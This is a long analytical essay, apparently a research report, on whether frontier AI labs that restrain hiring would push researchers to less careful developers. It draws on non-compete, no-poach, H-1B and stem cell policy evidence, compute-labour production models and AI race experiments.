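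Furman and colleagues attribute the pattern to unequal access to non-federal funding. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. A less famous university that depended on federal grants could not do this. Even Harvard needed a few years to raise the funds and build the separate laboratories that the rules required.

Some research did not happen in the meantime. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field." He had not moved abroad or changed employers. Others may have switched to adult or animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict. When Furman and colleagues used those fields as the comparison, human embryonic research in the United States fell behind only in 2002 and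 2003, though they suspect that switching between the fields makes this comparison less clear.

These estimates have some problems. Sixteen papers is a small base. The August announcement can explain little of the 2001 figure, because research takes at least six months to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute that figure to uncertainty after the 2000 election. The results also measure American output relative to other countries' output, so the American figure falls if laboratories in Israel and Singapore publish more while American output stays flat.

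#### Did it move abroad?

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found no significant effect on total American output. Most of the apparent disagreement with Furman and colleagues is about timing. Both studies found an early lag and then a recovery, but Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers from the field's first five years, so a large percentage fall in those years did little to the total for the decade.

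Their figures also show which countries lost ground.

| Authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

(The shares are for papers from 1999 to 2010, or from 1998 for RNA interference.)

Countries with flexible rules, such as Britain, Israel and South Korea, had an unusually large share of the work on human embryonic stem cells. The US share was at least as high as in the other two fields, so the flexible countries' extra share did not come from America. It came from countries such as Germany, Japan and France, many of which restricted the research itself and not just one source of money for it. Even there, the figures do not prove that work moved, because everyone else's share rises automatically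 if German scientists stop publishing on a subject.

Within the United States, the work did shift between states. Publications grew quickly in the states that began funding the field in 2005 and 2006 and declined in the states that never did. States spent $250 million on the field in 2007, about ten times what the federal government had spent in 2005. American scientists also wrote more papers with partners in permissive countries, which let them take part in work they could not easily fund at home.

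The policy could affect other countries even if no scientists emigrated. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as a reason to invest in the field. An AI lab that announced a hiring limit might similarly encourage its competitors to expand, and those that did would hire more researchers than the fall in pay alone would lead them to. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that China appealed to US researchers across biomedical fields, but mostly to those of Chinese origin, as the evidence on AI researchers would suggest.

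The stem cell limits delayed some American research by perhaps two or three years, and most of the funding that eventually replaced the federal money was also American. This was a delay in American output relative to the rest of the world's, and neither study shows that the world as a whole learned less about stem cells in those years. The result is therefore only mildly encouraging for hiring restraint, even though a year or two of delay is what many supporters of pacing want.

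### Which case is closest to a lab that declines to hire

| Restriction | Who faced the limit | Response | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan non-competes | Employees | Rate of moves to non-enforcing states rose by about a third (and doubled relative to the comparison states), but stayed very low | People who stayed but changed fields |
| No-poach agreements | Employers, by their own choice | Pay fell 5.6% and people moved less | How many went to outsiders |
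| H-1B limits | Foreign workers and the companies that wanted them | 0.4 to 0.9 hires abroad for each refusal | What happened to the people refused |
| Stem cell funding limits | Scientists who relied on federal money | Output fell by about half, then mostly recovered | Whether world output fell |

Displacement was largest where a substitute already existed. Multinationals with offices around the world replaced nearly every refused worker, and universities with rich donors replaced federal grants. Displacement was smallest where people had to move, as in Michigan, or leave the country. On this evidence, displacement in AI should be near the high end of the range, because researchers can often change employers without leaving their city and new employers can raise money faster than stem cell laboratories could. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion within about four months of its launch, while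 Harvard's stem cell institute needed two years to raise a twentieth of that.

These policies are only loosely comparable to hiring restraint because they limited different people. Hiring restraint limits the employer, whereas non-competes restrict where workers can go, visa rules keep workers out of a country, and the stem cell policy withheld government funds. Only the no-poach agreements limited employers, and they restricted whom a company could approach, not how many people it could employ. None of these policies paid people to stay out of risky work, as Western governments began to do for former Soviet weapons scientists in the early 1990s, or tried to find them other work.

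This difference could make displacement smaller or larger than in Glennon's study. The multinationals in that study wanted more staff and looked for a way round the visa limits. A lab that had sincerely chosen to restrain hiring would have no reason to do that, so its own foreign offices would not absorb the people it gave up. But its competitors would be free to hire them, whereas the visa limits applied to every company in the United States.

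A restraint on particular kinds of work most resembles the stem cell policy, with rival developers supporting the restricted work as California and Harvard's donors did. A limit on headcount is closest to the case of an engineer whose visa application failed. Glennon's data show what the employer did next, but not where the engineer went to work.

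## What a moved researcher adds to a less careful developer

The leakage rate only counts people, but a researcher who moves is rarely equally useful to both employers. An extra researcher may achieve little at a developer without the chips to test new ideas, but a great deal at one that lacks a method the researcher already knows.

### Computing power per researcher

As Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing power without researchers has nothing worth running. Economists often represent a pair of inputs like this by multiplying them:

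Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5

Y is research output, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the number of researchers. The exponents of 0.5 mean that one percent more of either input raises output by about half a percent. The marginal product of a researcher is the output that one more person adds while computing power stays the same:

marginal product = 0.5 × (K/L)^0.5

The output that one more researcher adds depends only on computing power per researcher. Suppose a restrained lab has 100 units of computing power for each researcher and a less careful developer has 10. One more researcher adds 5 units of output at the lab and 1.58 at the developer, which is 32 percent as much.

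In the earlier case with 67 percent leakage, the break-even hazard ratio was 1.5. If a researcher produces only 32 percent as much after moving, each unit of research at the new employer must be about 4.7 times as dangerous as at the restrained lab (1.5 ÷ 0.32) before restraint backfires. But a developer with four times the restrained lab's computing power per researcher would get twice as much research from the person who moved. The break-even ratio would then fall to 0.75, and restraint would backfire even if the developer's research were slightly safer than the restrained lab's.

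Recent work on AI research often uses exponents near 0.5, but these are judgements. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. Those exponents would change the 32 percent to 35 percent and the 4.7 to 4.2. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, guesses in a note that research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, which also implies an exponent of about 0.55 for labour.

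A tenfold gap in computing power per researcher should not last in an open market. If every developer pays the same salaries, one with few chips should stop hiring sooner than the others, because another researcher would not be worth the salary. The gap can persist where pay is lower or where export controls limit the supply of chips, so it is more plausible for a Chinese lab than for Meta or xAI. Meta's enormous offers in 2025 suggest that it expected a lot from each recruit.

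The equation also implies that restraint has a limited effect. A lab that gives up a tenth of its researchers but keeps all its chips loses only about 5 percent of its output, because each remaining researcher has more computing power.

### How far labour can replace computing power

Multiplying the two inputs assumes that a developer short of chips can make up for it moderately well with more people, but how well it can do so is disputed. Extra researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, but the developer eventually has to test their ideas on a large model, which takes many chips.

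The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of computing power to labour when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs replace each other fairly easily, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research. The equation above has a σ of exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs shifted their spending towards it. The estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which makes a realistic experiment more expensive even as chips get cheaper. The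 estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The table applies these values to a less careful developer with a tenth of the restrained lab's computing power per researcher, again with 67 percent leakage. It assumes the two inputs matter equally at the restrained lab.

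| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output one more researcher adds, relative to the restrained lab | Break-even hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 74% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 4.7 |
| 0 | none | restraint cannot backfire this way |

Whitfill and Wu do not say which estimate is right, and it cannot be determined from their data. They had 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and their staff counts mix researchers with salespeople. They also assumed that every lab used a third as much computing power on research as on training in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption damages the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments a lab could run.

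Later work has mostly built on the possibility of bottlenecks without measuring σ much better. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats better algorithms as partly a product of spending on computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, list shortages of people, experiments, computing power to run AI agents, and data as possible bottlenecks. They ask labs to publish how they divide research spending among these inputs, which would help show what another researcher is worth.

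### Methods that movers carry

So far we have counted the mover only as one additional researcher, but experienced researchers also know which methods work. If one of them brings a method that makes everyone at a 1,000-person developer 1 percent more productive, the effect is the same as adding ten researchers. If the method raises the developer's total output by 1 percent, perhaps by getting more from the same chips, the effect is the same as adding about 20, because with an exponent of 0.5, producing 1 percent more research takes 2 percent more staff.

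Suppose one mover in ten brings a method that adds as much as ten researchers. The average mover then adds as much as two ordinary recruits, and the break-even ratio falls from 4.7 to 2.4. If every mover brought such a method, the ratio would fall to about 0.4. That is unlikely because people from the same lab know many of the same methods, so the first few to arrive should bring most of the benefit.

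Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same week that better algorithms explained a large part of recent gains and that more efficient training lets models improve with the same or less computing power, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, six months of progress in methods is equivalent to 2.4 times the computing power for training, though no single researcher would bring six months of a lab's work to another developer.

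Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible if labs need huge numbers of experiments to find good methods but can then use those methods with little computing power. A developer with few chips would gain little from another person with untested ideas, but a lot from someone who already knew the results of experiments it did not have the chips to run.

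Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously. When METR examined the company's research in autumn 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of Anthropic's researchers presumably know what was redacted.

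Two things reduce the value of the methods a mover brings. First, many methods help only at large scale, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a model design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A small developer would gain little from learning about it. Second, methods also spread without anyone moving. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match a capability some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A developer that only wants to match last year's models may therefore need little help from a mover, although some of that fall could itself come from people changing jobs.

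*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) provides the best statistical evidence on knowledge moving with AI staff. It uses more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace where 3,502 US public companies hired their AI workers from. It then tests whether companies whose recruits came from employers with a larger share of AI workers had higher sales, after allowing for the companies' own staff, capital and materials.

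Wang and colleagues estimate that firms recruiting from employers with twice the share of AI workers have slightly higher sales, by about a third of one percent. They consider this large for such a small group, since AI workers were only about 0.2 percent of all staff. Relative to the size of the workforce, they estimate that the effect is two to three times that of ordinary information technology.

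The benefit also depended on the previous employer. Recruits from companies that experimented a lot or had few layers of management brought clear gains, while recruits from other companies brought little or nothing. Wang and colleagues think companies of the first kind produce generalists whose knowledge is useful elsewhere. If so, people from frontier labs, which run experiments constantly, should be unusually valuable. But the measure of flatness is a company's staff divided by its number of management levels, so a very large company can look flat just because of its size.

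Companies that are already doing well may also attract recruits from better places. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by using differences in how strictly states enforced non-compete clauses, and again found a positive effect. Their results are still far from the case here, because most of the companies do not build frontier models and higher sales do not necessarily mean faster research.

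### When AI does much of the research

AI does a growing share of researchers' work, which could make one more person either less or more valuable. Suppose AI systems have increased a lab's effective research labour tenfold. If the systems work independently, as nine extra researchers for each human, one more human is a small addition to a large workforce, and in the equation with exponents of 0.5 that person adds 32 percent as much as before. But if the systems work through people, so that each researcher gets ten times as much done, one more person adds 3.2 times as much.

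Cotra's account is closer to the second case. She describes Anthropic's staff as if each lived through ten days for every day outside, and thinks no amount of hiring could have sped up the company's research as much. She infers the tenfold figure from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Because people are only one of the inputs, she reasons, their work must have sped up by much more than that. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows engineers producing eight times as many lines of code, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

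These estimates are uncertain, and critics dispute how much of the acceleration comes from AI assistance. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. But its estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other labs, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more computing power for its faster researchers, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, suggests that Anthropic may simply have had the same improvement as OpenAI a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length.

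Even on the higher estimates, people still matter. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that, without more people or computing power, AI progress would keep accelerating only if each one-point gain on a capabilities index made research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9 percent, though rising.

A small group of researchers may matter most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many necessary tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI makes the other tasks easier, the human ones limit overall progress, and people who are good at them become more valuable. Choosing research directions is a likely example. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. If AI systems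 are the mediocre researchers, a less careful developer could gain more from one senior scientist than from dozens of capable engineers. A leakage rate based on headcount would then be a poor measure of the danger.

However, a mover does not take the old lab's private AI systems along. Suppose those systems make a researcher ten times as productive at the restrained lab, while the best tools available to the less careful developer make the same person only three times as productive. If the developer also has a tenth of the computing power per researcher, the mover adds only about 17 percent as much there, and the break-even ratio rises to 8.7. The gap in tools would be smaller for developers that can buy access to their rivals' best models.

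### Whether movers make the new employer safer

Someone who has tested models for dangerous behaviour at a careful lab could bring those tests to a less careful one. Even a small safety improvement could offset the extra research that moved researchers produce. In the earlier example, 200 researchers joined less careful developers that already employed 4,000. With exponents of 0.5 and no extra chips, they would raise research output by about 2.5 percent. If their arrival also made all the research there 2.4 percent less dangerous, the two effects would cancel.

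No study appears to have measured whether safety practices move with staff. Wang and colleagues measured sales, which a company could increase by learning to test its models less. Encouragingly, they found that useful knowledge depends on where people worked before, which suggests that habits from the old employer persist. But a researcher who moves can bring a test for dangerous behaviour much more easily than the authority to delay a release when a model fails it. The Swiss experiments on immoral work suggested that the people most likely to improve a harmful employer are the least likely to take a job there.

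A good study would compare developers' practices before and after they hired people from more careful labs. It would check whether they adopted tests that those labs already ran, used a larger share of their computing power for safety, or ever held back a model because of a test result. Comparing them with similar developers that hired from elsewhere would help separate the recruits' influence from that of new laws or public pressure. Even then, a developer might hire safety researchers because it had already decided to become safer, and the recruits would get credit for that decision.

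Meta rose two places in the Future of Life Institute's index after recruiting heavily from more careful labs in 2025, but nothing links the rise to the new staff, and one of the two places came from xAI's fall.

### How displacement affects the race

Researchers who move can also change how other developers behave, because a developer's willingness to take risks may depend on its position relative to its rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether relative position affects risk-taking in a simple two-player game. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10,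 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Races lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. In the fullest analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just chosen safely. This result is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and lost it when the analysis left out first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had also not planned to test it. The hypotheses they registered in advance failed, since raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

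The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of unsafe development. Participants' odds of choosing it were roughly 80 percent higher if their opponent had just done so.

If real developers behave like this, displacement has two opposite effects. A less careful developer that gains researchers and catches up may feel less need to take risks. The restrained lab loses some of its lead and may feel more need to take them, particularly if it sees its rival doing so. The second effect is more worrying because the restrained lab probably has the more capable models. But the participants were individuals playing for small sums, and the setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

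Displacement could also increase the number of developers, if researchers who cannot join a safety-minded lab start their own companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. By this logic, displacement could make AI development more dangerous even if the total number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

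In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up has a better chance of winning the commercial prize but bears only part of the extra risk, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals too. With three equal labs, each takes account of a third of the added danger, and with four, only a quarter. In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. The scenario is illustrative, not a forecast, and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

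In the same model, when one of the three labs acts alone and slows to the common pace, the other two also slow down a little, but the total risk falls much less than it would if the same rule bound all three. Gan warns that rivals might respond differently if the prize worked differently. The labs in the model compete only through their use of chips and cannot hire one another's staff, so the model leaves out the advantage that rivals would gain from the researchers a restrained lab turns away.

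## Restraint designs that invite displacement

Four designs would probably send many researchers to less careful developers: a hiring freeze or headcount cap at one lab, a cap on pay, a no-poach agreement among only the careful labs, and a ban on hiring whole groups of people. The case against them is based on arithmetic and a few loosely similar events.

### A freeze or headcount cap at one lab

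A headcount cap lets a lab replace people who leave, but a hiring freeze does not. The earlier illustrative lab of 1,000 researchers would normally hire about 1,590 people in a year and lose 70. If it caps its headcount at 1,000, it hires 70 people and turns away 1,520. If it freezes hiring, it turns away all 1,590 and ends the year with 930 researchers.

Every other employer can still hire these people. Research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown 23 percent a year since 2022, according to the Zeki data that Nolan reports, so many developers have vacancies and can hire without waiting for pay to fall. At the 82 percent leakage rate from the earlier one-lab example, turning away 1,520 people would give other developers about 1,240 more researchers.

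That number probably overstates the harm. Some of the other developers are almost as careful as the restrained lab, and a lab with few places will reject all but the candidates it rates highest.

But hiring more selectively under a headcount cap also weakens the restraint. Amodei attributes much of Anthropic's success to "talent density", meaning the quality of its staff rather than their number. In a July 2025 podcast interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he recalled that Anthropic told investors early on that it could do for $100 million what others could do for a billion. If good people make even a fraction of that difference, a lab could keep much of its speed under a cap.

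A freeze on all hiring would also stop recruitment that makes a lab safer. In August 2026 Anthropic had more than 500 open roles, including just over 60 in AI research and engineering and 47 in security, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), though one advertisement may lead to several hires. Security staff help keep competitors from stealing models, and a stolen frontier model could help a less careful developer more than a few extra recruits would.

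### A cap on pay

A lab that caps pay loses the candidates and staff its rivals value most, and they go to whichever developer pays most. If that developer is less careful, the cap sends researchers where safety-minded labs least want them. A lab that caps headcount also gives up researchers, but it can choose which ones.

A pay cap also saves money, which the lab can spend on chips or more researchers. If a cap drives away ten people who each earned $5 million a year, the lab saves $50 million a year. That would cover the base salaries of more than 120 staff software engineers at the $320,000 to $405,000 that Fore says Anthropic was offering. The lab might then have more staff than before, but it would have lost ten of its best people.

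#### Anthropic's refusal to match Meta

The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's response to Meta's recruiting drive in 2025. Amodei said on the podcast that he posted a company-wide message saying "we are not willing to compromise our compensation principles" to respond to individual offers. He said Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate it.

This ruled out individual counter-offers, but Anthropic could still pay everyone well. A year later it was paying more than any other AI lab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*.

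Few people are known to have left Anthropic for Meta. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Meta's first list of recruits for the division had seven researchers from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The recruit from Anthropic appears to have been Joel Pobar, who had worked on the systems that run its models. He had previously spent about 11 years at Meta (Reuters, 2025), so he may have had reasons besides money to go back. Anton Bakhtin also moved from Anthropic to Meta, according to heise online's *Meta on a shopping spree*.

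These numbers are consistent with Amodei's claim that Meta recruited far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies. But OpenAI was larger than Anthropic, and nobody outside Meta knows how many people at each lab received an offer. Anthropic's 80 percent retention rate doesn't confirm the claim either. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) cites the rate alongside the refusals, but Fortune (2025) had already published it on 3 June, before Meta's drive could have affected it.

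Staff also had a strong financial reason to stay. *We Don't Negotiate* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion when Burleigh wrote and was close to raising money at $170 billion. By May 2026 the valuation had reached $965 billion, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement that it had completed its stock market listing. An employee with shares worth $4 million at the first valuation would have had about $11 million at the second and $63 million at the third, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between. For many people, refusing Meta may have been the better financial decision.

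At Anthropic's listing price, shares linked to employees' options and stock awards were worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The average does not subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, and early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones.

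A lab that restrained its growth could not count on shares like these to keep people, because the shares could lose value if investors expected the lab to fall behind. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic's culture interview now includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the share price. Fore describes the question as asking how candidates would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate answered that he would not be happy. The question may help Anthropic find people who would stay through a restraint that reduced the value of their shares, but candidates can say they would stay without giving anything up.

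Other employers have found it harder to keep people. Meta hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, including Andrew Tulloch, who reportedly received $1.5 billion over six years, according to The Next Web (2026). They left despite having a mission and shares of their own, though there is no indication that Thinking Machines capped pay.

Some moves for money do not last. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) describes two of Meta's recruits returning to OpenAI within a month. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* reported that Tulloch was going to Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed it. These cases are only mildly reassuring for a lab with a pay cap, because it would have to win people back without raising its offer, and by then they could have taught the other developer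 what they knew.

### A no-poach agreement among careful labs

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed not to hire one another's researchers. If 100 people who would otherwise leave DeepMind followed the pattern in Zeki's data on past leavers, 25 would go to Anthropic, 14 to OpenAI, 21 to Meta and 40 elsewhere. The agreement would block the 39 moves to Anthropic and OpenAI.

If half of the 39 people stay at DeepMind, the other 19.5 need a different destination. Meta and "elsewhere" were attracting people in the ratio 21 to 40, so the simplest assumption is that the 19.5 divide in the same way:

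extra researchers at Meta = 19.5 × 21/61 ≈ 7

extra researchers elsewhere = 19.5 × 40/61 ≈ 13

Meta would gain 28 of the 100 people instead of 21, about a third more. The result depends heavily on how many people stay.

| Share of the 39 who stay at DeepMind | Number who stay | Extra at Meta | Extra elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.4 | 25.6 |
| Half | 19.5 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
| Three-quarters | 29.3 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
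| Nine-tenths | 35.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Nobody has measured the share who would stay. When the Silicon Valley companies agreed not to recruit from one another, their employees moved less often, which suggests the share could be high. But those agreements mostly stopped recruiters from approaching people who were not looking for a job, whereas the 39 people in this example have already decided to leave.

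The example also assumes that the agreement is a complete ban, although a weaker one might forbid only approaches from recruiters and let people apply for themselves. It assumes too that people who wanted to join Anthropic are as willing to choose Meta as anyone else. If none of them would choose Meta, and half of the 39 still stayed, Meta would gain only about 2 extra people, all of whom had wanted to join OpenAI.

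Restraint agreements could instead increase displacement if they reduce pay, as the Silicon Valley agreements did, because more people would want to leave. If ten more people decided to leave DeepMind and followed the same pattern, Meta would gain about three more.

A more basic flaw in the agreement, as a way to slow AI down, is that it shrinks the three labs only if people leave the group altogether. Without it, the 39 people would move between careful labs, and the group would lose nobody. With it, if everyone stays at DeepMind, nobody is displaced, but the labs have as many researchers as before. They might still slow down a little because new recruits would no longer carry methods between them.

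When half stay, the three labs lose 19.5 people and Meta gains 6.7 of them. The leakage rate is 34 percent if nobody in the "elsewhere" group works for a less careful developer and 100 percent if everyone in it does, with break-even hazard ratios of 2.9 and 1 respectively. The true rate is probably in between, since "elsewhere" could mean a university, a startup or xAI. These two leakage rates and their break-even ratios are the same in every row of the table where anyone leaves. Persuading more people to stay reduces the number displaced and the restraint by the same proportion.

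### Excluding whole groups

A lab might refuse to hire foreign nationals because it fears espionage, or new graduates because they need a lot of supervision. Either rule rejects people regardless of ability, so it turns away some of the strongest candidates.

Suppose a lab has 100 vacancies and ranks its applicants from best to worst. Forty percent of the applicants are foreign nationals, spread evenly through the ranking. If the lab cuts its vacancies to 60, it loses the people ranked 61 to 100. If it excludes foreign nationals instead, it loses 40 of the top 100, probably including four of the top ten, and must go down to about the 167th applicant to fill its vacancies.

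The lab still hires 100 people, so its headcount reduction is zero, and the leakage rate is undefined because that reduction is its denominator. Displacement still occurs, because the 40 foreign nationals look for work elsewhere and the lab replaces them with 40 lower-ranked people whom other developers might have employed. A less careful developer could end up with the same number of researchers but better ones.

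Foreign nationals also have fewer safe alternatives than other rejected candidates. They can apply to another careful lab if one excludes them, but if all the careful labs do, the remaining American options are companies such as Meta and xAI, and startups that may be unable to sponsor a visa. Excluding foreign nationals is therefore the design most likely to send researchers to Chinese labs. It might still be justified if it prevented the theft of a frontier model, but a lab could get some of that protection by limiting access to its most sensitive work. US law also generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin.

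Excluding new graduates should cause less displacement in the first year or two. They have no other lab's methods to pass on, and many can still choose a doctorate or ordinary software work, so they are probably less likely than experienced researchers to join another frontier developer when a lab turns them away. But a lab that hires only experienced people must recruit more of them from its rivals, and the graduates it rejects may get their training at less careful developers. The restraint also slows the lab very little at first, since new graduates contribute least when they start.

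### The argument for hiring more

If turning researchers away strengthens less careful developers, careful labs could weaken those developers by hiring more. The leakage formula supports this argument exactly when restraint backfires.

In the earlier case with 60 percent coverage and 67 percent leakage, suppose the careful labs hire 300 more people instead of giving up 300. Pay rises, less careful developers lose 200 researchers, and 100 people enter frontier AI from outside. If each researcher adds danger d at a careful lab and D at a less careful one, the total changes by

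300d − 200D

This is negative, meaning the world becomes safer, if D is more than 1.5 times d, which is the same break-even hazard ratio as for restraint. Under these assumptions, someone who thinks restraint would backfire should also think that hiring more would help. To reject both policies, they need a reason why the effects of hiring and restraint are not equal and opposite.

The main objection is that this reasoning could justify unlimited growth, because some developer will always be less careful and every lab can consider itself careful. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all hire defensively, they may mostly bid up the pay of one another's staff.

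The formula does set a limit, because the case for another hire weakens as careful labs grow. Once they employ 90 percent of the field, the break-even ratio rises from 1.5 to 3, since most additional recruits would come from outside frontier AI. The limit also tightens over time, because high salaries gradually draw more students into the field. Defensive hiring could therefore look successful at first but later leave a larger field. A lab that relied on this argument would need to say in advance when it would stop.

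A second objection is that hiring more researchers speeds up the race, since a careful lab may assign them to the systems that worry people most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that its core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not pace its development alone. The formula leaves out the possibility that rivals respond to Anthropic's growth by raising their own hiring budgets.

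Some people inside careful labs doubt their employers are safe enough to deserve more staff. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026). One resignation does not show how dangerous Anthropic is. But if work at the careful labs is nearly as dangerous as work elsewhere, D/d is close to 1 and defensive hiring makes things worse.

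Those who favour defensive hiring must show that recruits would otherwise have worked for a less careful developer, and that this developer did not replace them. If Meta has a fixed number of research posts and fills each vacancy from outside the field, hiring its staff only makes the field larger. The existing evidence is not very favourable to their case. SignalFire's 2025 figures show a strong flow of staff to Anthropic from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two developers closest to it in the safety index. Hiring from those two companies does little to weaken xAI or Mistral.

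Opponents have to show that most recruits would have left frontier AI or joined a lab of similar quality, or that rivals expand in response to a careful lab's growth. Labs already have some evidence that would help settle the dispute, because recruits often tell them which other offers they have. Counting those offers by company would show how many people Anthropic had kept from less careful developers, at least for the moment, but not whom those developers hired instead.

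## Restraint designs that reduce displacement

Climate policy has three main remedies for carbon leakage, and each has a rough counterpart in hiring. A government can persuade other countries to join its coalition. It can give factories free emission permits for every tonne they produce, so that they lose the permits if they move abroad. Or it can charge importers for the carbon that foreign factories emitted making the goods, which economists call a border adjustment.

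### How much the carbon remedies help

Carbon leakage clearly falls as a coalition covers more of the world's emissions, but estimates of how much it falls differ widely. In the modelling studies that Branger and Quirion gathered, the leakage rate fell by about 7 percentage points when the coalition grew from Europe alone (15 percent of world emissions) to the industrialised countries and China, without Russia (71 percent). Chen and colleagues estimate a fall of 4.7 points for every extra 10 points of coverage, which implies a drop more than three times as large for the same expansion.

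Free permits tied to output give companies a reason to keep producing at home. A steel mill receives permits for each tonne of steel it makes there, and it still saves money by emitting less per tonne. Chen and colleagues found that forecast leakage was about 9 points lower in scenarios with either this kind of subsidy or a border tariff. They pooled the two, so the estimate does not show the effect of either alone.

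Branger and Quirion found that average leakage was 14 percent without a border adjustment and 6 percent with one. After they allowed for the models' other assumptions, the adjustment still reduced leakage by about 6 percentage points. Charging imports from all sectors, not just energy-intensive ones such as steel, reduced leakage by a further 10.7 points, while basing the charge on foreign factories' own emissions instead of domestic figures reduced it by only 2.7.
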